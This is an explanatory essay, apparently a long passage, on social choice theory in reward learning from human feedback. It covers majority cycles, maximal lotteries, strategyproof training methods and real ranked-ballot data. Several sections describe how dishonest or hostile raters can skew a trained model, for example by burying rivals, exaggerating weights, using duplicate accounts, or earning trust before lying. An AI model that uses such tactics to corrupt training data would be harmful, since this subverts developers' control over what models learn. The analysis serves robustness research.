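Developers can make blue win by changing the data before they fit the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a single label, the majority's choice. Each of blue's 3–2 wins then counts as much as red's 5–0 win over green. Blue has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue gets the highest score. (The fit needs a small penalty on extreme scores, because otherwise an unbeaten answer's score would grow without limit.) The ranking now matches Copeland's, so a majority winner always comes first.

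*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives another condition. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises it as saying that RLHF respects majorities and elects the majority winner if a single rater labels each comparison. The reason is much the same, since one label makes every comparison an outright win.

But this majority can only be the majority among the labels collected. Suppose the developer picks one of the five raters at random for each pair of colours. Blue, the option that most people want, then wins both its contests only 36% of the time. Red wins both of its contests 40% of the time, and the three labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to the labels collected. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts will also tend to pool their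 single labels, which would bring back the split votes that the condition removes.

Both remedies assume that the reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best. Real reward models can't, because they calculate every score from shared features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They found that training such a model with the Bradley–Terry method, or with any of a broad family of similar methods, sometimes fails to reproduce the majority ranking. This can happen even when the majorities form a ranking that some choice of weights would match and every pair gets the same number of comparisons.

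These models can even reverse a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a case with six options in which every rater prefers one option to another, but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so the model may rank a pair that differs only slightly in the wrong order to better fit pairs that differ a lot. The Borda count doesn't cause this reversal, since it never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less.

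*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies the same kind of model. Dong and colleagues report that giving some comparisons more weight when fitting the model restores both respect for unanimity and respect for majorities.

### How often majorities form a cycle

None of these repairs helps when majority preferences form a cycle, because a list of scores always puts answers in order and so cannot reproduce one. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some list of scores agrees with every majority.

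They then calculate how likely cycles are. In their simplest model, at least three raters independently rank *n* answers at random, and the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − *c*₁*e*^(−*c*₂*n*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of *answers* grows. Dong and colleagues describe the result as being about a growing pool of raters, which is a different matter and can have the opposite effect.

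The more general version of the model shows why. Each answer has a weight λ, and each rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next answer with a probability proportional to its weight among those left. A rater then places answer 1 above answer 2 with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. If the list of answers is fixed and their weights differ, the majorities of a large enough panel will follow the weights, with no cycles. For instance, when two answers split raters 55 to 45 on average, a panel of 1,001 will favour the one with the greater weight 99.9% of the time. Cycles are the usual result when a small panel ranks a long list, because some of the many close contests will go against the weights by chance.

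With three options, cycles are uncommon even in theory. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of raters holding each of the six possible rankings, they found a cycle about 6% of the time.

A cycle also need not affect the winner. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The chance that a majority winner exists is therefore the more useful figure. In their model it also falls towards zero, but much more slowly. With three raters it is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. With more raters the rate gets closer to 1/*n*.

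The model requires the weights to stay within fixed limits however many answers there are, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better or worse than the rest. That is plausible for a hundred competent versions of the same poem, but much less so when half the answers contain an obvious mistake. The model also assumes that raters form their rankings independently, but people who follow the same instructions tend to agree. And if many of the answers are paraphrases of one another, a cycle among them hardly matters.

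Actual measurements are scarce. Dong and colleagues measured how badly the best single list of scores fits raters' choices, using ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human preferences between chatbot dialogues. The misfit grew as the reward model learned to tell more items apart. In their theory, cycles are one cause of misfit, and a coarse model can hide a cycle by treating different answers as the same. But the misfit doesn't show how many cycles there are, because it can also occur without them. In the example of five raters and three colours, there is no cycle, yet the best-fitting scores put blue's chance against red at 42% instead of 60%. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that real preferences can be cyclic, but that study is about voters in a large electorate, not people rating text.

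Cycles are hard to count in ordinary training data because the same group has to compare all three pairs among three answers, and Dai and Fleisig note that developers have no guarantee about who rates what. If each pair has a different rater, the labels may form a cycle even though the group's preferences do not, as in the 24% of cases above. It is therefore still largely unknown how often people who rate text really form cycles.

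### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, does not use scores. The developer trains a model to predict, for any two answers, what share of raters would prefer the first. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that more raters would prefer to those from other versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training is a *maximal lottery*, a way of choosing winners that Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed.

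A maximal lottery is the solution to a game. Two players each name an option, and the one whose option wins head-to-head collects the margin from the other. If there is a majority winner, a player who names it can never lose, so the lottery always picks it. For the five raters, it picks blue. If the majorities form a cycle, every option loses to some other, and a player has to choose among them at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities with which a player at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent names.

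For three options in a cycle, the solution is short. If A beats B by *a* votes, B beats C by *b* and C beats A by *c*, the probabilities are

P(A) = *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), P(B) = *c*/(*a* + *b* + *c*), P(C) = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*).

Each option's chance is proportional to the margin in the one contest it takes no part in.

Maximal lotteries also do well when judged by total benefit to raters. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and others which assumes that all raters are honest and follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the best available answer can be worth at least about η times as much to raters overall as the one RLHF picks. For Nash learning, this ratio is at most about η/2, and no method can guarantee a lower one from a single comparison per rater.

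### What the lottery does to burial

In the 100-rater example, if B's 44 main supporters bury A, the majority winner, the Borda count, maximin and ranked pairs all elect B. On the reported ballots, A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 80 and C beats A by 8. The maximal lottery therefore gives A a probability of 80/90, or 89%, B 9% and C 2%.

A keeps most of its chance because C, the only option that beats it, loses heavily to B. A player who named C against an opponent who usually names A would lose heavily whenever that opponent named B, so a small chance of B is enough to deter this. The false ballots have created a cycle, which ranked pairs breaks by discarding A's narrow win over B, but the lottery does not have to discard that win.

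Burying A may still benefit B's supporters. Suppose they value B at 10 and C at 0. If they value A at 5, they get 5 by voting honestly and an average of 5.3 by burying A. They gain from burying A whenever they value it at less than 8.

B's supporters can also do much better with a less obvious lie. If 39 of the 44 report C, B, A and the other five report B, C, A, then B's margin over C shrinks from 80 votes to 2 while the other two margins stay the same. B's probability rises to 67%, A's falls to 17%, and the average value to B's supporters rises to 7.5. This strategy is risky and requires precise information, because if two more of them report C, B, A, then C becomes the majority winner and is certain to win. Even so, it shows that A's 89% probability is the result of one particular lie and is not guaranteed under others.

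A single rater can sometimes gain too, no matter how strongly they feel about each option. Suppose the buried ballots are sincere, and one of the five raters who rank C, B, A reports C, A, B instead. A's margin over B then grows from 2 to 4. C's chance rises from 2.2% to 4.3%, and the chance of A, the rater's last choice, falls from 88.9% to 87.0%. Maximal lotteries are therefore not strategyproof even when only one rater lies. This is expected from Gibbard's 1977 theorem, since the strategyproof lotteries it allows cannot always elect the majority winner. In this example, A also becomes less likely to win because a rater ranked it above B, which is a known weakness of the rule.

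*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a different test. It requires a limit, based on a group's size, on how much the group can get by misreporting, and only a group that includes every rater may make its favourite certain to win. Neither the Borda count nor maximal lotteries pass. Failing the test does not by itself show that raters can gain by lying, because under a maximal lottery 51 honest raters out of 100 who share a favourite already make it certain to win. Any method that always elects the majority winner fails for the same reason. The random ballot passes, since each option's chance equals its share of first places, but Kim and colleagues show that nobody can run it on pairwise comparisons alone, because different sets of first choices can produce the same head-to-head results.

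## Training methods that allow for dishonest raters

Neither ordinary reward-model training nor Nash learning gives every rater a reason to be honest. Researchers have recently designed several methods meant to provide one, or to limit the damage when raters lie. These methods make different assumptions about why raters lie, so one that works against self-interested raters may fail against hostile ones.

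### One liar among *k* raters

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that each of *k* raters values an answer by a weighted sum of known features, such as length or humour. The weights are private and differ between raters. Each rater compares *n* pairs of answers that the developer chose. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with their true weights, while a dishonest rater makes every comparison as if they held other weights. Raters care about what the trained model does, and the developer wants to maximise the raters' average benefit.

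The simplest example has two raters and two answers. Answer a scores 1/2 on both features, and answer b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second.

| | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average after the lie | 0.25 | 0.375 |

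If both raters are honest, a method that maximises the average chooses a. Rater 1 prefers b and can get it by pretending to dislike the second feature, which doesn't matter to them. The lie raises rater 1's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and cuts rater 2's to zero, so the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

With only two options, a majority vote would give nobody a reason to lie. This method gives raters a reason because it also counts how strongly they feel. Rater 1 honestly prefers b by 0.25 and rater 2 prefers a by 0.5, so rater 1 has to exaggerate to win. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against a method that maximises the benefit to the worst-off rater.

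The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten raters each value answer a at about 0.1, while an eleventh values a at 0 and answer b at 0.01. Answer b also has a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to care about that feature as strongly as the method allows, b's score can slightly exceed the other ten raters' combined score, and the total benefit falls from about 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this to prove that one liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. The case is extreme because the method lets one rater claim a preference as strong as those of all the honest raters combined.

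### The cost of making honesty optimal

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has.

The proof treats training as an election. It gives each answer its own feature, so that raters can rank the answers in any order. It also supposes that each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less, and the rest at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method then works as a strategyproof voting rule, so by Gibbard's theorems it must be a lottery over rules that follow a single rater and rules that choose between two fixed options.

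Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite but share a second choice, which each values at 0.99. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. Following one rater, even one drawn at random, gives about a tenth of the best total. Choosing between two fixed options does no better when there are many answers, because the shared second choice could be any of them.

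The shared choice is also the majority winner, since nine of the ten raters prefer it to any given favourite. A Condorcet rule would therefore elect it, but such a rule is not strategyproof.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by adding an assumption about the features and by accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. Their algorithm, the *pessimistic median*, has five steps:

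1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons separately, to estimate that rater's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the rater's data can't rule out. The range is narrow for features that varied a lot between the pairs and wide for features that hardly varied.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's range and find the median weight for each feature. Do this for every combination, to get all the medians that are consistent with the data.
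4. Score each *policy*, meaning each way of choosing answers to prompts, by the benefit it would bring under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 guards against policies that look good only because there is little data about them, and the median guards against dishonest ratings. Suppose the developer can set each feature anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, independently of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. In effect, the raters hold a majority vote on each feature, so a rater gains nothing by exaggerating or reversing a preference.

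This works only if the average feature values that policies can produce fill a *hyperrectangle*, a box with one dimension for each feature. The two-answer example breaks this condition because moving from a to b raises the first feature but lowers the second. Suppose three raters with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 2) face the same two answers. The median weights are (1, 1), which favour a by 1 to 0.75, and the last two raters also prefer a. But if the first rater falsely reports (3, 0), the median becomes (3, 1), which favours b by 2.25 to 2 and overturns the majority's choice.

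Features of text often conflict in this way, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough. A weighted sum also implies that a rater always wants more of a feature or always wants less. A developer could represent a preference for medium-length answers by adding the square of the length as a feature, but length and its square can't vary independently, so this would violate the box condition.

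If the condition holds, the number of raters is odd, and the developer knows everyone's weights exactly, the median selects the majority winner whenever there is one. Any other policy sets at least one feature against a majority's wishes, so it would lose to the same policy with that feature changed.

But there may be no majority winner. Suppose an answer can include up to three sections, on law, medicine and money. Each of three raters values the section on their own subject at 3 and each of the others at −1. The median weight for every section is −1, so the method leaves out all three and everyone gets 0. If the answer included all three, everyone would get 1. The majority preferences form a cycle, because two of the three raters favour each step when the sections are removed one at a time, yet all three prefer the full answer to the empty one. Any two raters could get the full answer by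 both claiming to want every section, so groups can manipulate the method.

### What the guarantees require

When the developer must estimate the weights from noisy choices, a rater can gain slightly by exaggerating, because this makes the method less likely to mistake a weak liking for a dislike. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*),

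where *d* is the number of features and κ measures how well the rater's comparisons cover every policy the method might choose. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit.

The coverage requirement is unusually strict because a lie could steer the model towards any policy. Each rater's comparisons must therefore be informative about all policies, whereas guarantees for training on honest raters' comparisons usually need data only about the best one. For example, if a rater never sees two answers that differ in humour, the method can't estimate how much that rater values humour. Raters can't reduce their own coverage, because the developer chooses the pairs.

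Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how far the average benefit can fall short of the best possible:

constant × √(*d* log(*k*/δ)/*k*) + constant × *k* × κ* × √((*d* + log(*k*/δ))/*n*).

Here κ* measures how well the raters' data cover the best policy. The left-hand term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The right-hand term comes from errors in estimating the weights. It shrinks with more comparisons per rater but grows with the number of raters. Ignoring the logarithms, halving both terms takes four times as many raters, each making 64 times as many comparisons.

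The left-hand term also depends on the median weight approaching the average as raters are added. This happens if raters' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. With 1,000 copies of each rater in the three-section example, the median weight for each section is still −1 while the average is +1/3. The proof requires only that extreme weights be rare, which doesn't rule out such cases, so the guarantee needs a further condition such as symmetry.

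Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments, so the case for the pessimistic median is purely mathematical. It also relies on features that are easier to separate than those of ordinary text.

### Voting on each query

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) hold votes on queries instead of features. They too assume that raters value options by weighted sums of features, but their trained model only chooses between two given options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. A rater's overall benefit is an average over all such queries. If an extra vote for an option never makes the model less likely to choose it, honesty is optimal, because the usual argument for two options applies to each query separately.

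Ordinary RLHF meets this condition in a special case. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF's overall effect on each rater is the same as answering every query by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's label. RLHF is therefore strategyproof if raters always choose the option they prefer and the training queries match those the model will face in use. If labels are noisy, a rater who would honestly choose their preferred option 60% of the time can gain by choosing it every time.

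This result is compatible with the two-rater example, where the method estimated how strongly each rater felt and added up the estimates. It is also compatible with burial under the Borda count, which can benefit a rater when a model picks one answer out of many. A chatbot that writes its own answers is closer to that situation than to choosing between two given options.

Drawing one rater at random and following that rater's preferences throughout is also strategyproof here. In the worst case it loses almost all of the achievable benefit, for example when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a slight preference the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The loss was limited in all four, because that pattern of preferences did not arise. Some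 of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would still have been better off with a model that chose at random.

### Payments, track records and corruption limits

Other approaches drop the box condition but make different demands.

| Approach | What it assumes raters want | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | A model they like, at a low price | A way to charge raters for their influence |
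| Weights based on past accuracy | More weight or more pay | The right answers, at some later time |
| Tolerance of corrupted labels | Anything at all | A limit on the number or share of false labels |

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as departments of a company, that share one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer then maximises the groups' total benefit, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group can usually gain by lying. A group that sees some value in every answer, but prefers some to others, can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least.

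Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory, which charges each group for the benefit that others lose because it took part. In the two-rater example, ignoring the penalty, an honest rater 1 pays nothing, because a would also win without rater 1. If rater 1 lies, rater 2 loses 0.5, so rater 1 pays 0.5 and is left with 0.25, half of what honesty would give. An honest rater 2 pays 0.25, because without rater 2 the method would choose b, which is worth 0.25 more to rater 1.

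Charging honest participants may suit customers who commission a model, but not people hired to label data. A developer could pay hired raters a fixed wage and deduct the charge from it. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training objectives, the only payments that always make honesty optimal are the VCG charge plus an amount that doesn't depend on a group's own report. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

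Sun and colleagues tested their scheme on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with two simulated groups and no human raters. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. In another, one valued the general quality of summaries and the other their faithfulness. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its preferences got a model it liked better, but the extra charge outweighed the gain in every case. The developer chose from a limited set of blended models.

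Computing the exact charges requires an extra training run for each group, to find what would have happened without that group. Comparing the final model with versions saved during training avoids these runs but loses the strict guarantee. Short extra runs keep the guarantee, but the developer may end up paying the groups.

A training method without a proof that it withstands dishonest raters needs testing against a wide range of lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes auction systems trained to make honesty the best strategy for bidders. During training, developers search for profitable lies and penalise them. A weak search misses some of these lies, so a system can seem safe in training and then fail when a more determined bidder finds one.

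Payments also rely on each participant having stable preferences. An AI rater's preferences may change with its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem that, when they do, any payment scheme has some assignment of prompts under which honesty isn't always optimal.

Raters may also care more about their standing than about the model. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, study workers who report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for example about whether a road is congested. The platform averages the reports using a weight for each worker. Once it learns the truth, it multiplies each worker's weight by

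1 − α × (average squared error),

where α is a small step size. A worker who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%, so honesty preserves the most weight.

Other formulas can reward exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, the truth is either 0 or 1, and a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of it, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the chance of a 1 is 60% can then expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60% and 0.6 by reporting 80%. Even a standard exponential formula, which multiplies weights by *e*^(−squared error), makes it best for this worker to report about 68%. Judging workers by their agreement with the majority encourages them to copy the majority. Taking the median report avoids these incentives but doesn't identify the most accurate worker.

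Over *T* rounds with *N* workers, the average squared error of Hao and Duan's method exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(ln *N*/(2*T*)). With five workers, this limit is 0.12 after 500 rounds and 0.012 after 50,000. If the platform's checks are wrong at a rate of at most ε, the limit rises by up to 2ε. Hao and Duan also trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to tell whether radio channels were busy. Their method did better than five alternatives, including the median, but the reports came from radio measurements, not human judgements.

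The method can't be used to decide which tone people prefer, because there is no right answer to check against. Peer prediction is meant for such cases. It scores raters by how their answers relate to other raters' answers.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless raters without checking individual labels. They show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ on average, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). When μ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model's answer about half the time over hundreds of comparisons is probably guessing, and the developer can discard that user's labels. But an honest user who likes both models equally would also choose it about half the time, and a user who lies on only one topic could look attentive.

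Corruption-robust methods make no assumption about motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe earlier work in which Debmalya Mandal and others assume an attacker can alter both the answers and the labels in a fixed share of the data. Alexander Bukharin and others consider only reversed labels. To see the basic idea, suppose an attacker has changed at most 5% of the labels for a single pair of answers, A and B. If 60% of the labels now favour A, at least 55% did originally, so A had the majority before the attack. If only 52% now favour A, either answer could have had the original majority.

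*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends such guarantees to several AI agents learning to act together. If an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the data, the limit on the error is nearly proportional to ε when the data cover all the relevant behaviour, and to √ε when coverage is weaker. When ε is 1%, for example, √ε is 10%. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) considers an attacker who sees each true label before deciding whether to reverse it. The training method needs the maximum number of reversals in advance and can't expose reversals by repeating a question.

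### Self-interested and hostile raters

Payments, the pessimistic median and accuracy weights all rely on making lies unprofitable, so hostile raters can get around each of them.

Under VCG payments, a hostile rater with enough money can afford to do damage, and duplicate accounts can make it free. If rater 1 in the two-answer example reports (1, −1) from two accounts, b wins by 1.5 to 0.5. Without either one of those accounts, b would still win by 0.75 to 0.5, so neither account changes the result on its own and neither pays anything. Self-interested raters can use duplicate accounts in the same way.

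Under Hao and Duan's method, a hostile worker can report honestly until they have most of the weight and then start to lie. In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. At the recommended step size for that setting, about 0.05, a worker who turned hostile with 90% of the weight would keep at least half of it for about 40 rounds, even if all the others were perfectly accurate from then on.

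The median gives a hostile rater only one vote on each feature, which limits the damage when the vote isn't close. But if raters favour more humour by six to five, one hostile member of the six can reverse the result by claiming to dislike humour. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee about average benefit doesn't cover hostile raters, because it assumes that raters are either honest or self-interested.

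Corruption-robust methods can fail in the opposite way. They may tolerate 5% false labels from even the most determined attacker, but if every rater gains by exaggerating, far more than 5% of the labels may be false. On a panel of ten, a single self-interested rater supplies 10% of the labels. Even with these methods, a rater who expects a close vote may still have a reason to lie, because a few false labels within the limit can change the result.

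Tolerating false labels also disadvantages honest minorities. If 5% of raters sincerely want something unusual, their labels can look exactly like those of an attacker who controls 5% of the data, so a method that barely responds to such an attack will barely respond to those raters either.

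## What recorded ballots show

The harm insincere raters can do depends on the honest preferences they start from, and recorded ballots are the main evidence of what those preferences usually look like.

### How often a majority winner exists

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for majority winners in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Contests | Average options | Average voters | With a majority winner |
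|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% (all but two) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| Australian mayoral and state elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |

Twenty-eight of the US contests were elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, and the rest were for public offices. The online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. The averages in the last row cover only the polls that had a majority winner.

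Public elections almost always have a majority winner, but about a quarter of the online polls don't. A panel that ranks chatbot answers is usually more like the polls, with few raters and many options, so the cause of this difference matters.

Ties are part of the reason, since a poll in which the top two options tie has no majority winner even without a cycle. If two options are equally popular, ten voters will split evenly about 25% of the time, and 300 voters about 5% of the time. According to CIVS's *The Marquis de Condorcet*, voters on the site may also rank options as equal, so even an odd number of voters can produce a tie. At most 26% of the polls, and probably fewer, therefore lack a majority winner because of a cycle.

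The number of voters seems to matter most to whether a majority winner exists. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* gives figures from Andrew Myers, who runs CIVS. Of the polls with at least ten votes, 83% had a majority winner. Of those with at least 300 votes, 98.8% did, which is almost exactly the Scottish rate. CIVS tells its users that a majority winner exists about 99% of the time, but that figure is right only for its large polls.

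Chance can reverse some of the contests, as it can with small panels that rank many answers. If 55% of a large population prefers A to B, a majority of nine people drawn at random will favour B 38% of the time. With 301 people, this falls to about 4%.

Having many options makes this worse but can't explain the gap by itself, because Scottish elections have seven candidates on average and rarely lack a majority winner. The difference between politics and other subjects doesn't explain it either. Durand built profiles from Netflix users' ratings, each covering 3 to 11 films and at least 1,000 users, and 99.30% of the profiles had a majority winner.

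A developer who asks ten people to rank nine answers should therefore expect that there will fairly often be no majority winner. Using an odd number of raters and banning equal rankings would prevent ties, but accidental cycles would become rarer only with more raters or with answers that differ more in quality.

### Two real cycles

The two US elections without a majority winner both came very close to having one. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who ranked Manigo above Hutchinson had ranked them the other way, Hutchinson would have been the majority winner. He won under instant-runoff and would also have won under maximin or ranked pairs.

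A 2021 Minneapolis city council election, which Robin Wonsley Worlobah won under instant-runoff voting, was closer still. Among roughly 10,000 voters, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab head to head by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab could have made Arab the majority winner by switching the two.

If maximin and ranked pairs compare margins, they elect Arab, whose only defeat is by 15 votes. Todd and Volić instead list Worlobah as the winner under both rules. They may have used versions that measure a defeat by the number of votes on the winning side, not by the margin. The two measures always agree when everyone ranks every candidate, but many of these voters left some candidates unranked.

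Todd and Volić also found 14 Scottish elections without a majority winner. Maximin, ranked pairs and a related Condorcet rule, the Schulze method, agreed on the winner in all 16 cases, apart from two ties. The choice between these three rules therefore seldom matters for cycles in ordinary elections.

### Alaska and Burlington

In August 2022 Alaska used instant-runoff voting for the first time, to fill its seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, worked out how many people cast each kind of ballot. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, independently reached the same totals.

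| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first-choice votes and was eliminated first. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich would have won head to head against both Peltola, by 87,859 to 79,451, and Palin, by 101,217 to 63,618, so Begich was the majority winner. More than 47,000 of Peltola's voters had ranked Begich second, but the count never used those rankings.

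The missing second choices probably don't change this conclusion. The 21,272 people who ranked only Palin expressed no preference between Begich and Peltola. Overturning Begich's lead would have required about 70% of them to prefer Peltola, but 90% of the Palin voters who ranked a second candidate chose Begich.

*The Australian Vote* (2025) shows that this can't happen under instant-runoff if the majority winner has more than a third of the first places. While three or more candidates remain, the one in last place can't have more than a third of the votes, so the majority winner reaches the final two and wins there. Begich had only 28.5% of the first places, which is below that threshold.

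Some of Palin's voters could have prevented Peltola's win by compromising. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, observe that if 5,400 of those who ranked Begich second had put him first, he would have won instead of Peltola, their last choice. By the totals above, 2,582 would have been enough, because Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 votes and each switch would have closed the gap by two.

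Those voters would have done better to stay at home, since Begich would also have won if 5,164 of them had not voted. Extra support could also have made Peltola lose. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Peltola would have lost to Begich.

The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which had five candidates, showed the same problem. Plurality voting would have elected the Republican, Kurt Wright, and instant-runoff voting elected the Progressive, Bob Kiss, but the majority winner was the Democrat, Andy Montroll.

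Todd and Volić identify no other case among their 538 US elections, which run to 2024. The failure rate is therefore about 0.4%, but in many of those elections one candidate had more than half of the first-choice votes, and such a candidate always wins under instant-runoff. Graham-Squire and McCune collected 182 US elections without such a candidate, including Alaska and Burlington, and the rate among these is about 1%. It is presumably higher in close three-way races, but there have been too few for a reliable estimate.

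The Borda count would have elected Begich, who collected 189,076 votes across his two head-to-head contests, against 170,717 for Peltola and 149,644 for Palin. Plurality would have elected Peltola. Under approval voting, Clelland found that any of the three could have won, depending on which voters approved a second candidate. If each candidate's voters had approved their second choice at the same rate, Begich would have needed about 36% of those who ranked a second choice to approve it in order to win, or about 1.25 approvals per ballot. In three-candidate races in St. Louis, voters approved only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average, so Peltola would probably still have won.

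### How often a group could have changed the result

Durand tested voting rules on two sets of profiles. The first comes from Netflix users, who rated films from one to five stars. Each of its 2,243 profiles consists of a set of films and the users who rated all of them. The second comes from 162 US elections whose ballots the campaign group FairVote had collected. Netflix users often gave two films the same rating, and voters often left candidates unranked, so Durand filled in the missing preferences at random. Repeating this for each profile produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

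Durand treated the recorded preferences as sincere and, as in the model, let all voters who preferred a rival to the winner coordinate any false ballots. In 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles, no group could gain by lying under instant-runoff.

Instant-runoff was usually safe, mainly because most profiles have a super winner, an option with more than the average number of first places in every set of options that includes it. Durand found one in 94.05% of the Netflix profiles and 96.20% of the FairVote profiles, and they account for nearly all the cases in which instant-runoff was safe. Resistant winners, which protect every Condorcet rule, are much rarer, appearing in about 7% of the Netflix profiles and 41% of the FairVote profiles.

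Among the other rules, maximin, ranked pairs and their close relatives have manipulability rates that differ by less than half a percentage point in profiles with at least five options. The rates for Baldwin, Nanson and Kemeny are also close to one another. On the Netflix profiles, the maximin group is easier to manipulate than instant-runoff, and the Baldwin group is easier still when there are more than three films. Black's rule and Copeland are generally easier to manipulate than either group, and the Borda count is among the easiest of all the rules.

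The gap between rules widens as the number of options grows. Even with 11 films, groups could manipulate instant-runoff in fewer than 12% of the Netflix profiles. Of the ten losing films, the average number that a group could make win was about eight under the Borda count, about five under the Schulze method and 0.3 under instant-runoff.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman give exact rates for elections with three candidates. They used 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5. They treated every set of three politicians in a survey as a separate election, which gave them 126,637 elections. The last column of the table shows how often each rule elected the politician with the highest total rating when everyone voted honestly.

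| Rule | No group could gain by lying | Elected the highest-rated politician |
|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 100% | 52% |
| Instant-runoff | 98% | 94% |
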